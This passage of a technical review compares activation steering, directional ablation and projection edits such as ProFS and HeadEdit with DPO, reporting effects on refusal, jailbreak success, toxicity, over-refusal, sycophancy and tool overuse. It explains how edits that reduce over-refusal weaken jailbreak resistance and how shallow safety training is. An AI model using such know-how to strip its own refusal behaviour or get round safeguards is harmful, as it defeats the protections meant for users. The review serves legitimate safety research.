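Most methods made the models answer more harmless requests without a significant loss on MMLU or GSM8K. In Llama 3.1 8B, 97% of responses to plainly harmful requests were safe at the start, and the methods changed this share by −10 to +1 points. When harmful requests included a jailbreak, the share started at 55% and fell by 19 to 30 points. In the other three models, the share of safe responses to harmful requests with a jailbreak fell by 5 to 18 points.

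Goyal and Daumé think this happens because a jailbreak makes the model represent a harmful request much like a harmless one. In Qwen2.5 7B, the activations for disguised requests lay close to those for harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests also affects the disguised ones. Steering can have side effects outside refusal too. Models steered to trust a supplied document over their own memory also became easier to mislead with irrelevant text.

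### Cosine with the refusal direction

A developer could try to screen out risky vectors by checking their cosine similarity with the refusal direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* supports this approach, since in five of six models the cosine explained at least 85% of the variance in how much a vector changed the success of jailbreaks. Jailbreaks succeeded more often with vectors that pointed away from refusal, such as the one for sycophancy, and less often with vectors that pointed towards it.

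Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its effect on refusal. The correlations in their three models were between −0.22 and −0.11, and the confidence intervals rule out a moderate positive correlation. Asymmetry can't explain this result, because a safety check concerns only the vector's effect on refusal, not the reverse.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* took its 85% figure from the kind of jailbreak that showed the clearest effect, while Ong and colleagues scored refusal without jailbreaks, on prompts that ranged from everyday to borderline. The cosine may therefore predict resistance to some jailbreaks but not how a model treats ordinary requests.

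A high correlation also doesn't mean that the overlap with refusal causes most of the damage. In the study that reported the 85% figure, removing the overlap from the vectors shrank the change in jailbreak success by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. The cosine may mostly be a marker for something else in the vector, so a low cosine is not enough to show that a vector is safe.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, trained a direction so that removing it from a steering vector would restore refusal of harmful requests, keep the vector's intended effect and avoid new refusals of harmless requests. In Qwen2.5 7B, jailbreaks succeeded 24.5% of the time without steering and 35.0% with it. Removing the known refusal direction from the vector lowered the success rate only to 33.6%, while removing the trained direction lowered it to 15.7%.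 Across the three models tested, the corrected vectors had on average between 88% and 113% of the original vectors' intended effect. Refusals of harmless requests on XSTest rose by up to about four points compared with the original vectors.

Li and Kasneci's experiment shows that a safer vector with nearly the same effect exists, which is useful, but it does not establish their conclusion that the damage comes from a separable part of the original vector. If the correction only removed damage, the success rate should have returned to 24.5%, but it fell well below that. Subtracting a direction can also add refusal. For example, if the second coordinate tracks refusal, the steering vector (1, 0) contains none. Removing its component along (0.6, −0.8) leaves (0.64, 0.48), which pushes the model towards refusing.

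### What carries over to ablation

Apart from Fafuła's, these results come almost entirely from steering. For a single token, ablating $\hat r$ from an activation $x$ is the same as steering along $\hat r$ with strength $-\hat r^{\top}x$. A behaviour that changes under steering along a direction can therefore also change when ablating that direction.

The size and sign of a side effect don't carry over between steering and ablation in the same way, because steering adds the same amount of the direction to every token, while ablation removes however much each token already has. In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, Dang and Ngo found that average cosines with the refusal direction were negative for ordinary prompts and positive for harmful ones, so removing the direction pushes harmful prompts away from refusal but ordinary prompts towards it. The same edit could have opposite side effects in two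 models if their activations on ordinary prompts have opposite signs along the direction. That might explain why stated confidence fell in Gemma and rose in Qwen, but Fafuła did not measure the activations.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested both kinds of edit on the same 18 datasets and three models. Two of their five methods delete a direction and three add a vector. They measured side effects by the root mean square change in score on every dataset outside the target,

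$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y_d^{\text{edited}}-y_d\big)^2},$$

where $y_d$ is the original score on dataset $d$. Squaring prevents a gain on one dataset from cancelling a loss on another.

Averaged over methods and models, reasoning scores changed by less than two points, while social behaviour, moral judgement and political views changed most. Suppressing refusal made models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong a conversation unnecessarily, so reducing over-refusal this way could worsen sycophancy. The effect on moral judgement was severe in Llama 3.1 8B but negligible in Qwen2.5 7B. Edits meant to reduce made-up answers shifted political views to the left in Gemma 2 2B and to the right in Llama.

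Siu and colleagues normally discarded settings that changed the first-token probabilities on harmless prompts too much. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled, so the filter screens out some of the worst edits.

Ablation also reduced resistance to jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé's five methods included the over-refusal edit from Wang, Hu and colleagues, which deletes a direction instead of adding one. The edit changed the share of safe responses to plainly harmful requests by at most five percentage points in each of the four models, but it lowered the share under jailbreaks by 9 to 25 points.

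## What preference training changes inside a model

Deleting a direction changes every activation that has a component along it, whether or not the model was about to misbehave. Preference training could be more selective, because it adjusts the weights to fit examples of what the model should and shouldn't write. Whether it is depends on what those adjustments change inside the model. Young notes that these changes may also affect how easily an edit can undo the training, but didn't measure this in the newer models of the 2026 study. Most of the evidence dates from 2024, and much of it concerns toxicity (insults, slurs and swearing) in models that are now old.

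### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared GPT-2 medium before and after DPO. GPT-2 medium dates from 2019 and has 355 million parameters and no chat training. Each of its 24 MLP layers consists of 4,096 neurons. Neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, and the layer's output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=\phi(k_i^{\top}x).$$

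The function $\phi$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into small negative numbers. The key vector therefore determines which activations switch the neuron on, and the neuron then adds its value vector to the residual stream.

To find neurons that promote toxicity, the researchers trained a linear probe on 561,808 labelled comments and picked the 128 value vectors closest to it in direction. Many of these vectors raise the probability of swear words. On 1,199 prompts that tend to draw toxic text, GPT-2 had an average toxicity score of 0.453. Subtracting one of the vectors from the last layer's activations lowered the score to 0.305.

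For DPO, the researchers paired harmless continuations of encyclopaedia sentences with toxic ones. After training on about 6,000 pairs, the score was 0.208. Yet the toxic value vectors had barely changed, and every weight vector in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The toxic neurons fired less because the activations reaching them had shifted away from their key vectors.

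That shift came from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of those vectors moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but still added to it because a neuron that is switched off has a slightly negative activation, which reverses the sign of its contribution. If the activation is −0.1 and training moves the value vector by −0.01 along some direction, the neuron adds 0.001 along it, and a thousand such neurons add 1.

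Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypassed the toxic capability without removing it. As a check, they amplified the key vectors of seven toxic neurons in the trained model, and the toxicity score went back up to 0.458. This shows that the toxic vectors still worked. It is weaker evidence that DPO reduced toxicity by suppressing them, since amplifying the same neurons would probably also make a model without DPO training more toxic.

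### Small shifts across all the neurons

A more direct test is to quiet only the toxic neurons and measure how much toxicity falls. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, using GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They took each model before DPO and set its 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO, changing nothing else. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral 7B, and about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The mechanism Lee and colleagues found therefore accounts for only a small part of DPO's effect.

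The rest of the reduction in toxicity came from slight changes in activation across all the MLP neurons. If $t$ is the toxicity direction, a neuron with activation $m_i$ and value vector $v_i$ contributes $m_i\,(v_i^{\top}t)$ to toxicity. DPO reduced toxicity by lowering the activation of neurons whose value vectors point towards $t$ and raising the activation of neurons whose value vectors point away from it. It also changed many neurons in the opposite way, so between 42% and 48% of neurons ended up contributing more to toxicity than before, which partly cancelled the reduction.

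Yang and colleagues then imitated DPO without any training. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, up or down depending on the direction of the neuron's value vector. The table gives the toxicity scores from this edit and from subtracting the probe direction at the last layer.

| Model | Original | DPO | Probe subtracted | 55% of neurons edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.310 | 0.203 |
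| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.335 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.216 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.350 | 0.125 |

The many small neuron edits did at least as well as DPO in every model, while subtracting one vector did worse. DPO roughly doubled Llama's perplexity, which the neuron edits barely changed. But the models' continuations of encyclopaedia sentences were less like the real ones after the neuron edits than after DPO. The 55% figure comes from comparing settings on these same measurements, which makes the neuron edits look slightly better than they are.

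Such diffuse changes can still add up to a shift along one direction in the residual stream. This may partly explain why deleting a single direction can undo so much training, though these experiments concern toxicity rather than refusal.

### Which inputs the change affects

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied how selective the weight changes are. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each prompt combines an operation with some text, and only certain combinations count as unsafe, much as "design" in English is harmless with "cycle" but not with "bomb". The models first learned to follow all instructions, then to answer the unsafe ones with a fixed "null" token. The researchers compared three methods for this second stage: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning, which trains a model away from bad responses.

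One study examined the weight change $\Delta W$, the weights after training minus the weights before, mainly for the first MLP matrix in the last two layers. $\Delta W$ was mostly a sum of a few terms $uv^{\top}$, each of which adds $u$ to the output in proportion to the input's component along $v$. The $v$ vectors lined up with unsafe inputs, so the change had almost no effect on safe ones. This pattern was clearest after DPO and the other stronger forms of training.

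The $u$ vectors pointed mostly in directions that the original matrix could not produce. A random $u$ would often do the same, because such a matrix often has four times as many outputs as inputs and so can reach only a quarter of the output dimensions. The more useful evidence is that changes from ordinary instruction training lay outside those dimensions much less.

In weight orthogonalisation, $v$ is fixed at $W^{\top}\hat r$, so the edit affects any input for which the original matrix's output had a component along $\hat r$. Preference training can instead fit $v$ to the inputs in its examples, which is a good reason to expect it to be more precise, at least on inputs that resemble those examples.

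Preference training is less effective on inputs that don't resemble the unsafe prompts used in training. When Jain and colleagues disguised unsafe prompts, the activations resembled those of safe prompts, and $\Delta W$, the weight change from training, had little effect on them. After DPO, the weakest kind of disguise still worked 31.5% of the time and the strongest 97.2%. Goyal and Daumé gave a similar explanation for why steered models lose resistance to jailbreaks, so training has no obvious advantage over steering here.

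In these small models, safety training also concentrated the variation in activations on unsafe prompts mostly along one direction. The largest singular value of their covariance matrix made up about 62% of the total, compared with 12% for safe prompts.

The researchers found similar clusters of safe and unsafe activations in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using 500 instructions. But they compared each chat model with its base model, which lacks all of the chat training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training.

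### The first few tokens

Training can also change a model's predictions more at some points in a response than at others. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured the KL divergence between a chat model's predictions and its base model's at each token of harmful answers to 330 requests. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

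A second experiment measured how much those first tokens matter. Llama 2's chat model began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers supplied openings like these to the base models, which had no safety training, and let them continue. The table shows the percentage of responses that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Base model | No opening supplied | "I cannot" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
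|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.6 | 16.4 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 85.4 | 8.7 | 1.0 |

A base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, because its training data contains many of them. Training can therefore make the model look safe on ordinary tests by changing little more than the opening of its responses. Qi and colleagues argue that neither supervised fine-tuning nor RLHF discourages this. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, once the model's own responses all open with a refusal, training includes almost no examples of what follows a harmful opening. The comparison was again between chat and base models, so it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from preference training in particular.

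If refusals and compliant responses differ mostly in their openings, that would also explain why researchers can select edits by their effect on first-token probabilities.

Changes to training can make the effect less shallow. Qi and colleagues extended it further into the response by training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from DPO in stages. Across three models, staged DPO scored about three times as high in total as standard DPO on the paper's measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

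The model's activations, however, still contain information about harm late in a response, even when standard training has not taught the model to act on it. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers took the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, inserted them partway through a response, and read the activations there. The further a harmful response had gone, the more easily a linear classifier could identify it as harmful.

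### ProFS: removing toxicity by projection

If DPO leaves the toxic value vectors in place, an alternative is to edit them directly. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) does this with a method called ProFS ("projection filter for subspaces"). ProFS uses the same kind of data as DPO, pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, but no training. At each layer, it takes one embedding, a vector representing the whole text, for each text and goes through three steps.

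1. Stack the embeddings of the toxic texts as the rows of $X^{\text{tox}}$ and those of their partners as the rows of $X^{\text{non}}$. Subtract one from the other, then remove the component along $\mu$, the average non-toxic embedding:
$$T=(X^{\text{tox}}-X^{\text{non}})\Big(I-\frac{\mu\mu^{\top}}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}\Big).$$
2. Compute the singular value decomposition $T=U\Sigma V^{\top}$. Its leading right singular vectors $v_1,\dots,v_k$ are the directions in which the pairs differ most. Combine them into a projection, $P=\sum_{i=1}^{k}v_iv_i^{\top}$.
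3. Replace each MLP output matrix $W$ in the upper layers with $W'=(I-P)W$.

With $k=1$, the last step is weight orthogonalisation restricted to those matrices. Uppaal and colleagues used $k=2$ for GPT-2 medium and $k=10$ for larger models.

Removing $\mu$ is the same correction that Dang and Ngo later used in Centered Ablation. In GPT-2, $\mu$ points towards punctuation and words such as "the" and "and". When the researchers skipped the correction, toxicity fell much further, from 48% to 9.9%, but only because the model had stopped making sense. It continued "The quick brown fox" with "urchin", and its perplexity roughly tripled.

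The effect also depends on which layers are edited. Editing layers 15 to 24 of GPT-2 lowered toxicity to 26.8%, while editing layers 1 to 10 raised it to 74.6%.

Behind the three steps is a factor model, which treats each embedding as a sum of a few hidden parts. For pair $i$,

$$x_i^{\text{tox}}=a_i\mu+Bf_i+Cg_i+\varepsilon_i,\qquad x_i^{\text{non}}=a_i'\mu+Cg_i+\varepsilon_i'.$$

The columns of $B$ are toxic directions and those of $C$ are subject-matter directions. The vectors $f_i$ and $g_i$ give the amount of each in the pair, and the $\varepsilon$ terms are noise. Subtraction cancels $Cg_i$ and the projection removes $\mu$, leaving the toxic part plus noise. Without noise, the leading singular vectors would span exactly the toxic directions, apart from any component along $\mu$.

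The most questionable assumption is that both texts in a pair have the same subject matter. In one pair, the non-toxic text describes a film made of interviews and the toxic text describes a "dumpster fire" in a garbage dump, so they share little beyond their opening. Accordingly, only the first two singular vectors in GPT-2 pointed to swear words, while the third and fourth pointed to words such as "disclaimer" and "nation". With $k=10$, the edit may well delete some directions unrelated to toxicity.

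### Is the edit a denoised DPO step?

Uppaal and colleagues argue that ProFS does cleanly what one step of DPO does noisily. The simplest case is a choice between two next words after the same prompt. As *MetaSteer* (2026) sets out, the gap between their log-probabilities is

$$\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)=h^{\top}(e_w-e_l),$$

where $h$ is the final activation and $e_w$ and $e_l$ are the output vectors of the preferred and dispreferred words. The fastest way to widen the gap is to move $h$ along $e_w-e_l$. For a single choice of this kind, DPO therefore pushes the activation along one fixed direction, just as steering does.

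To extend this to weights, the argument replaces most of the network with a single matrix $W$, so that the probability of the next word $y$ after text with embedding $x$ is proportional to $\exp(e_y^{\top}Wx)$. Starting from the reference model, one step of DPO on $N$ pairs then changes $W$ in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(e_i^{\text{non}}\,(x_i^{\text{non}})^{\top}-e_i^{\text{tox}}\,(x_i^{\text{tox}})^{\top}\Big),$$

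where $e_i^{\text{non}}$ and $e_i^{\text{tox}}$ are the output vectors of the next word in each text. Substituting the factor model shows that this sum contains the toxic directions $B$, mixed with $\mu$, subject matter and noise. DPO needs many pairs to average out the noise. ProFS estimates $B$ by singular value decomposition and deletes it outright.

Measurements in GPT-2 give some evidence for the link. The researchers computed the first DPO gradient $G$ for the MLP output matrices and measured $\lVert PG\rVert/\lVert G\rVert$, the fraction of the gradient's norm that lies in the toxic subspace. A random matrix would give about 0.04, since the subspace has 2 of 1,024 dimensions. The DPO gradients gave much higher ratios, especially in later layers and when more preference pairs were used. But the ratio stayed below 0.5, so less than a quarter of the gradient's squared norm was in the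 subspace that ProFS deletes.

The derivation wrongly drops the normalising constants that make the probabilities sum to one, on the assumption that they cancel between the two texts. They cancel only if both texts have the same embedding, but the argument depends on the embeddings being different. Keeping the constants fixes the error by subtracting an average output vector from each $e$, and every term is still an output vector times an embedding.

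DPO and ProFS act on different sides of the matrix $W$. In the DPO step, the embeddings take the place of $v$ in $uv^{\top}$, so the step changes how $W$ responds to toxic text. ProFS changes what $W$ writes, because it removes toxic directions from the place of $u$. The two methods agree only to the extent that the output vectors of toxic words lie in the same subspace as the embeddings of toxic text. In GPT-2, these vectors and embeddings probably overlap, because the top singular vectors point to swear words.

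Real DPO also takes many steps, and the later ones differ from the first. Each pair's gradient carries the weight

$$c=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l),$$

as *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) explains. This starts at $0.5\beta$ for every pair. By the time $\beta\Delta$ reaches 2 it is about $0.12\beta$, so pairs the model has learned count for less, while the embeddings themselves keep changing. Nor does the loss control where the probability goes. Both responses in a pair can become less likely during training, as happened in the small model Pythia-410M. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that even one update can shift probability to a response that was in neither half of the pair. A projection involves none of this.

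The two methods are best compared after full training. If half the length of a toxic neuron's value vector lies in the toxic subspace, deleting that part with ProFS leaves a vector whose cosine similarity with the original is 0.87. Lee and colleagues found that after DPO, the similarity was above 0.99 for every toxic value vector. The methods have similar effects on word probabilities, with swear words becoming less likely and common words more likely as researchers apply the changes to more layers. But a model trained with DPO still contains its toxic vectors, while ProFS removes much of what they add to the model's activations. I would accept the argument only as an account of where DPO starts.

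### ProFS and DPO in numbers

Uppaal and colleagues tested both methods on five models released between 2019 and 2023, using 500 pairs for ProFS and 2,000 for DPO. They measured toxicity as the average score from an automatic classifier, in per cent.

| Model | Toxicity: original | DPO | ProFS | Perplexity: original | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.0 | 36.4 | 26.8 | 29.7 | 29.9 | 32.5 |
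| GPT-J 6B | 45.3 | 43.7 | 37.4 | 13.2 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.5 | 45.3 | 43.5 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5 | 36.4 | 30.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.5 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.8 |

ProFS reduced toxicity more in four of the five models. The exception was Mistral-SFT, the only model with supervised fine-tuning and so the closest to a chat model. ProFS also harmed general language modelling more, raising perplexity by 7 to 10% in every model except OPT. Average accuracy on seven multiple-choice and yes-or-no benchmarks changed by less than a percentage point in the four larger models.

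The clearest advantage of ProFS is that it needs little data. With 50 pairs it brought GPT-2's toxicity down to 30.6%, while DPO left it at 47.4%. With 500 pairs the figures were 26.8% and 37.6%, and doubling the data again changed almost nothing for either method. For ProFS, the theory predicts this levelling off. With one toxic direction and random noise, the bound on the error in the estimated direction is proportional to

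$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}+\frac{1}{\sqrt d},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, 1,024 in GPT-2 medium. The sum falls from 0.17 at 50 pairs to 0.08 at 500, but only to 0.06 at 1,000. ProFS was also faster, taking 16 seconds on 500 pairs where DPO took 187.

Mislabelled data made an even bigger difference. When the researchers swapped the labels in half of the 500 pairs, DPO left GPT-2 slightly more toxic than before training, at 51.4%. ProFS still reduced toxicity to 28.2%, because swapping a pair's labels only reverses the sign of one row of the difference matrix, and the singular vectors don't depend on those signs. If two pairs have differences (2, 0) and (−2, 0) because one is mislabelled, their average is zero, so the difference in means gives no direction, but the leading singular vector is still (1, 0).

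ProFS has this robustness because it ignores which text in each pair is labelled as preferred. It finds the axis along which the texts differ and deletes it. This works for toxicity, where the aim is to remove the axis, but it would not suit a behaviour that the model should show more of. ProFS also gives no protection against pairs in which neither text is toxic.

Uppaal and colleagues also tried broader preferences, editing Mistral 7B with 500 pairs from a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. A GPT-4o mini judge preferred the edited model's responses to the original's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for DPO. I wouldn't read much into the gap, because in one published example from a related test, where the prompt asked for help with a scam, the judge preferred an edited model's answer that repeated "You can't, but you can certainly try" several times.

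DPO also did worse in these comparisons than in other studies. Uppaal and colleagues lowered GPT-2's toxicity by 24% with DPO and by 44% with ProFS. Lee and colleagues lowered it by 54% using DPO with about 6,000 pairs from the same data. Yang and colleagues, who had 24,576 pairs available and used the same toxicity classifier as the ProFS study, got a 61% reduction with DPO. The starting scores differ between the studies, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Even so, ProFS seems to work better when data are scarce or badly labelled, while DPO seems to work better on GPT-2 when there are thousands of good pairs.

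## Experiments that compare editing with preference training

The comparison of ProFS with DPO covered one behaviour, toxicity, in models from 2023 or earlier. Newer studies compare DPO with an editing method using the same pairs of responses, and the outcome depends on whether the aim is to remove a behaviour or strengthen one. An edit that removes a behaviour only has to take away something the model already does, while one that strengthens a behaviour, such as refusal under pressure, has to produce it on prompts where the model currently doesn't show it. DPO was far better than steering at strengthening refusal. The results were much closer for removing over-refusal or needless tool use, and the edit sometimes did better.

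### Strengthening refusal with the same 5,406 pairs

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tried to make three chat models comply less often with harmful requests. The models were Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Every method used the same 5,406 prompts, each with one safe and one unsafe response. DPO treated the safe response as the preferred one. Three steering methods used the pairs to work out a change to the activations at one layer:

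- Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the difference in means between safe and unsafe responses, scaled to unit length.
- Probe steering trains a linear classifier to separate the two kinds of response, and adds the direction that the classifier found.
- Flow steering trains a small network $u$ that takes an activation and returns the direction in which to move it, so that unsafe activations move towards safe ones.

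Flow steering moves each activation in three steps, with $T=0.7$ setting the total amount of movement:

$$h_{k+1}=h_k+\tfrac{T}{3}\,u(h_k,t_k).$$

Here $t_k$ is the time assigned to step $k$. Since $u$ depends on the activation, two activations can move in different directions, unlike in CAA and probe steering.

The table shows the success rates of two jailbreaks, AIM and refusal suppression, along with over-refusal on XSTest and accuracy on MMLU. All figures are percentages averaged over the three models. A judge model labelled the jailbreak responses, and its labels matched a human reviewer's on 98.6% of a sample of 624.

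| Method | AIM | Refusal suppression | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | 28.8 | 20.5 | 65.9 |
| DPO | 2.7 | 1.7 | 27.7 | 65.3 |
| CAA | 40.7 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 66.3 |
| Probe | 40.9 | 28.9 | 20.3 | 65.7 |
| Flow | 30.8 | 19.8 | 28.1 | 61.6 |

DPO changed the target behaviour most and hardly affected MMLU accuracy, but it raised over-refusal by 7.2 points. Flow steering raised over-refusal by about as much and lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.3 points, with roughly a quarter of DPO's benefit under AIM. CAA and probe steering had no side effects, but this isn't evidence of precision because they didn't change the target behaviour either.

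Most of these side effects occurred in the smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B. DPO raised its over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts it refused, from 47.6% to 69.2%, and flow steering lowered its MMLU accuracy from 57.6% to 43.2%. In Llama, DPO stopped both jailbreaks completely, while over-refusal fell from 10.8% to 8.8% and MMLU accuracy fell from 65.2% to 62.4%. DPO was therefore fairly precise in Llama and much less so in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

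### Why simple steering did so little

One direction might still strengthen refusal even though CAA failed, because the added vector had a length of 1, which may be tiny compared with the activations. Guan and colleagues later tried strengths up to 4 at several layers, but most settings still had little effect.

In one setting, strength 4 at layer 16 of Llama, a CAA vector meant to make the model safer made it refuse less. The average success rate of jailbreaks rose from 38.8% to 61.8%, and over-refusal fell from 11.5% to 2.0%. The vector came from the last token of complete responses, so it may represent how safe and unsafe texts end more than whether the model will refuse. Arditi and colleagues' vector, which did induce refusal, came from the end of the prompt.

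DPO also differs from CAA in that it learns from a preference loss and can change matrices throughout the model. Some methods combine a preference loss with a single vector. *YaPO* (2026) describes BiPO, which leaves the weights frozen and learns a steering vector with a loss like DPO's. YaPO does the same with a sparse vector, built from the features of a sparse autoencoder. *Activation Steering Meets Preference Optimization* (2025) uses PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, to learn vectors for models that process images and text. Testing one of these methods on the 5,406 pairs would show how much of DPO's advantage comes from its loss and how much from its ability to change more of the model.

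### The amount and quality of data

DPO's advantage depended on having thousands of preference pairs. Guan and colleagues varied the number of pairs for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Refusal suppression succeeded 34.9% of the time in the unmodified model, and the table gives the success rate after modification.

| Pairs | DPO | CAA | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.9 | 34.5 | 31.8 |
| 500 | 28.8 | 34.3 | 27.6 |
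| 1,000 | 24.0 | 34.6 | 26.3 |
| 2,000 | 12.8 | 34.3 | 26.9 |
| 5,406 | 0.3 | 34.9 | 25.6 |

Flow steering did better than DPO with up to 500 pairs but, like ProFS, gained little from more.

The small-data results probably understate what DPO can do. DPO made two passes through the data in batches of 256, so 100 pairs allowed only about two weight updates, compared with just over 40 for 5,406 pairs. Flow steering made ten passes in much smaller batches. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that larger sets also meant more training, so the table doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of more updates.

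The quality of the pairs also mattered. The 5,406 pairs were filtered from a dataset of 63,094, and each contains one safe and one unsafe response. Refusal suppression succeeded 9.9% of the time after DPO on the whole dataset, compared with 0.3% after DPO on the filtered pairs.

Training with DPO on a single area, such as toxicity, also generally made models safer in other areas. This helps if the aim is to strengthen refusal in general, but it is an off-target effect for a developer who wants more caution on only one subject.

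### HeadEdit: an edit at the output

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, compared an edit with DPO on behaviours that a developer would want to remove. They targeted over-refusal, sycophancy about facts, and needless tool use, as when a model opens a calculator to add 2 and 3. Their method edits the final activation $h$, just before the output matrix $W$ turns it into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. It has three steps:

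1. For each training prompt, take one undesirable and one desirable response, summarise the final-layer activations of each response as one vector, and subtract the desirable vector from the undesirable one. This gives a difference $\delta_i$ for prompt $i$.
2. Subtract the average difference $\mu$ from every $\delta_i$, and compute a singular value decomposition of the result. The leading one to eight directions, in which the differences vary most, form the columns of a matrix $V$.
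3. When the model is about to write its first token, replace $h$ with
$$h'=(I-\alpha VV^{\top})h.$$

The resulting change in the logits is

$$\Delta z=-\alpha\,(WV)(V^{\top}h).$$

$V^{\top}h$ measures how much of each direction this prompt's activation contains, and $WV$ converts those amounts into changes for every token. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary directional ablation with several directions, and a value above 1 reverses the activation's component along those directions.

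Suppose there are only two coordinates and two possible first words. The first coordinate is the logit of "Sorry" and the second is the logit of "Here". If $h=(3,1)$, the probability of "Sorry" is 88%. If $V$ contains only the direction $(1,0)$, then $\alpha=1$ gives $(0,1)$ and lowers the probability to 27%, while $\alpha=2$ gives $(-3,1)$ and lowers it to 2%.

Subtracting $\mu$ in the second step is unusual, because most other methods rely on $\mu$, the difference in means. He and colleagues subtract it because it may reflect a format or tone that all the undesirable responses share. However, $\mu$ can also contain useful information about the behaviour. For tool use in Llama 3.2 3B, the eight leading directions contained only 43% of the squared length of $\mu$, and replacing one of them with $\mu$ raised accuracy from 65.6% to 66.8%. They kept $\mu$ only in that case.

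### Scoring both sides of a decision

A model can stop overusing tools by never using them. To detect this, He and colleagues first ran each original model without tools. A task that the model solved this way didn't need a tool, and the rest did. If $O$ is the share of the $N_0$ tasks that need no tool on which the model calls one anyway, and $K$ is the share of the $N_1$ remaining tasks on which it calls one, then

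$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{(1-O)N_0+K N_1}{N_0+N_1}.$$

Reducing tool overuse can lower accuracy if the model also makes fewer of the tool calls it needs. This happened in Llama with SADI-Head, a rival method that amplifies selected attention heads. It cut the overuse rate, $O$, from 100% to 5.8%, but $K$, the rate at which the model called tools it needed, fell from 98.3% to 11.5%. Because about 64% of the tasks needed a tool, accuracy dropped from 63.2% to 41.1%. HeadEdit lowered overuse only to 68.3%, but $K$ stayed at 86.6% and accuracy rose to 67.0%.

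Accuracy on the over-refusal test also counts both the harmless requests a model answers and the harmful requests it refuses. In every example of the sycophancy test, the user is wrong or has no grounds for objecting, so the test can't measure whether an edited model still accepts a valid correction.

### HeadEdit against DPO

He and colleagues trained models with DPO on the same pairs, changing the weights through small added matrices (LoRA). They also applied HeadEdit to the DPO models, using the directions and strength they had chosen for the original models. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

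| Behaviour | Model | Original | HeadEdit | DPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Qwen3 4B | 57.0 | 66.1 | 59.2 | 66.4 |
| Tool use | Gemma 3 4B | 52.0 | 54.9 | 54.0 | 55.8 |
| Tool use | Llama 3.2 3B | 63.2 | 67.0 | 61.6 | 68.7 |
| Over-refusal | Qwen3 4B | 60.6 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 68.6 |
| Over-refusal | Gemma 3 4B | 65.7 | 70.3 | 80.0 | 76.0 |
| Over-refusal | Llama 3.2 3B | 85.1 | 86.9 | 79.7 | 85.7 |
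| Sycophancy | Qwen3 4B | 37.8 | 47.1 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| Sycophancy | Gemma 3 4B | 25.3 | 30.9 | 31.5 | 38.9 |
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.2 3B | 42.7 | 49.4 | 61.0 | 58.5 |

In all three models, HeadEdit did better than DPO on tool use and worse on sycophancy, though only slightly worse in Gemma.

The over-refusal accuracies for Llama are not comparable across the three models. Together with the separate rates for harmless and harmful requests, they imply that about 75% of the test prompts were harmless for the original model and HeadEdit, but only about 66% for DPO. The separate rates are better for comparing the models.

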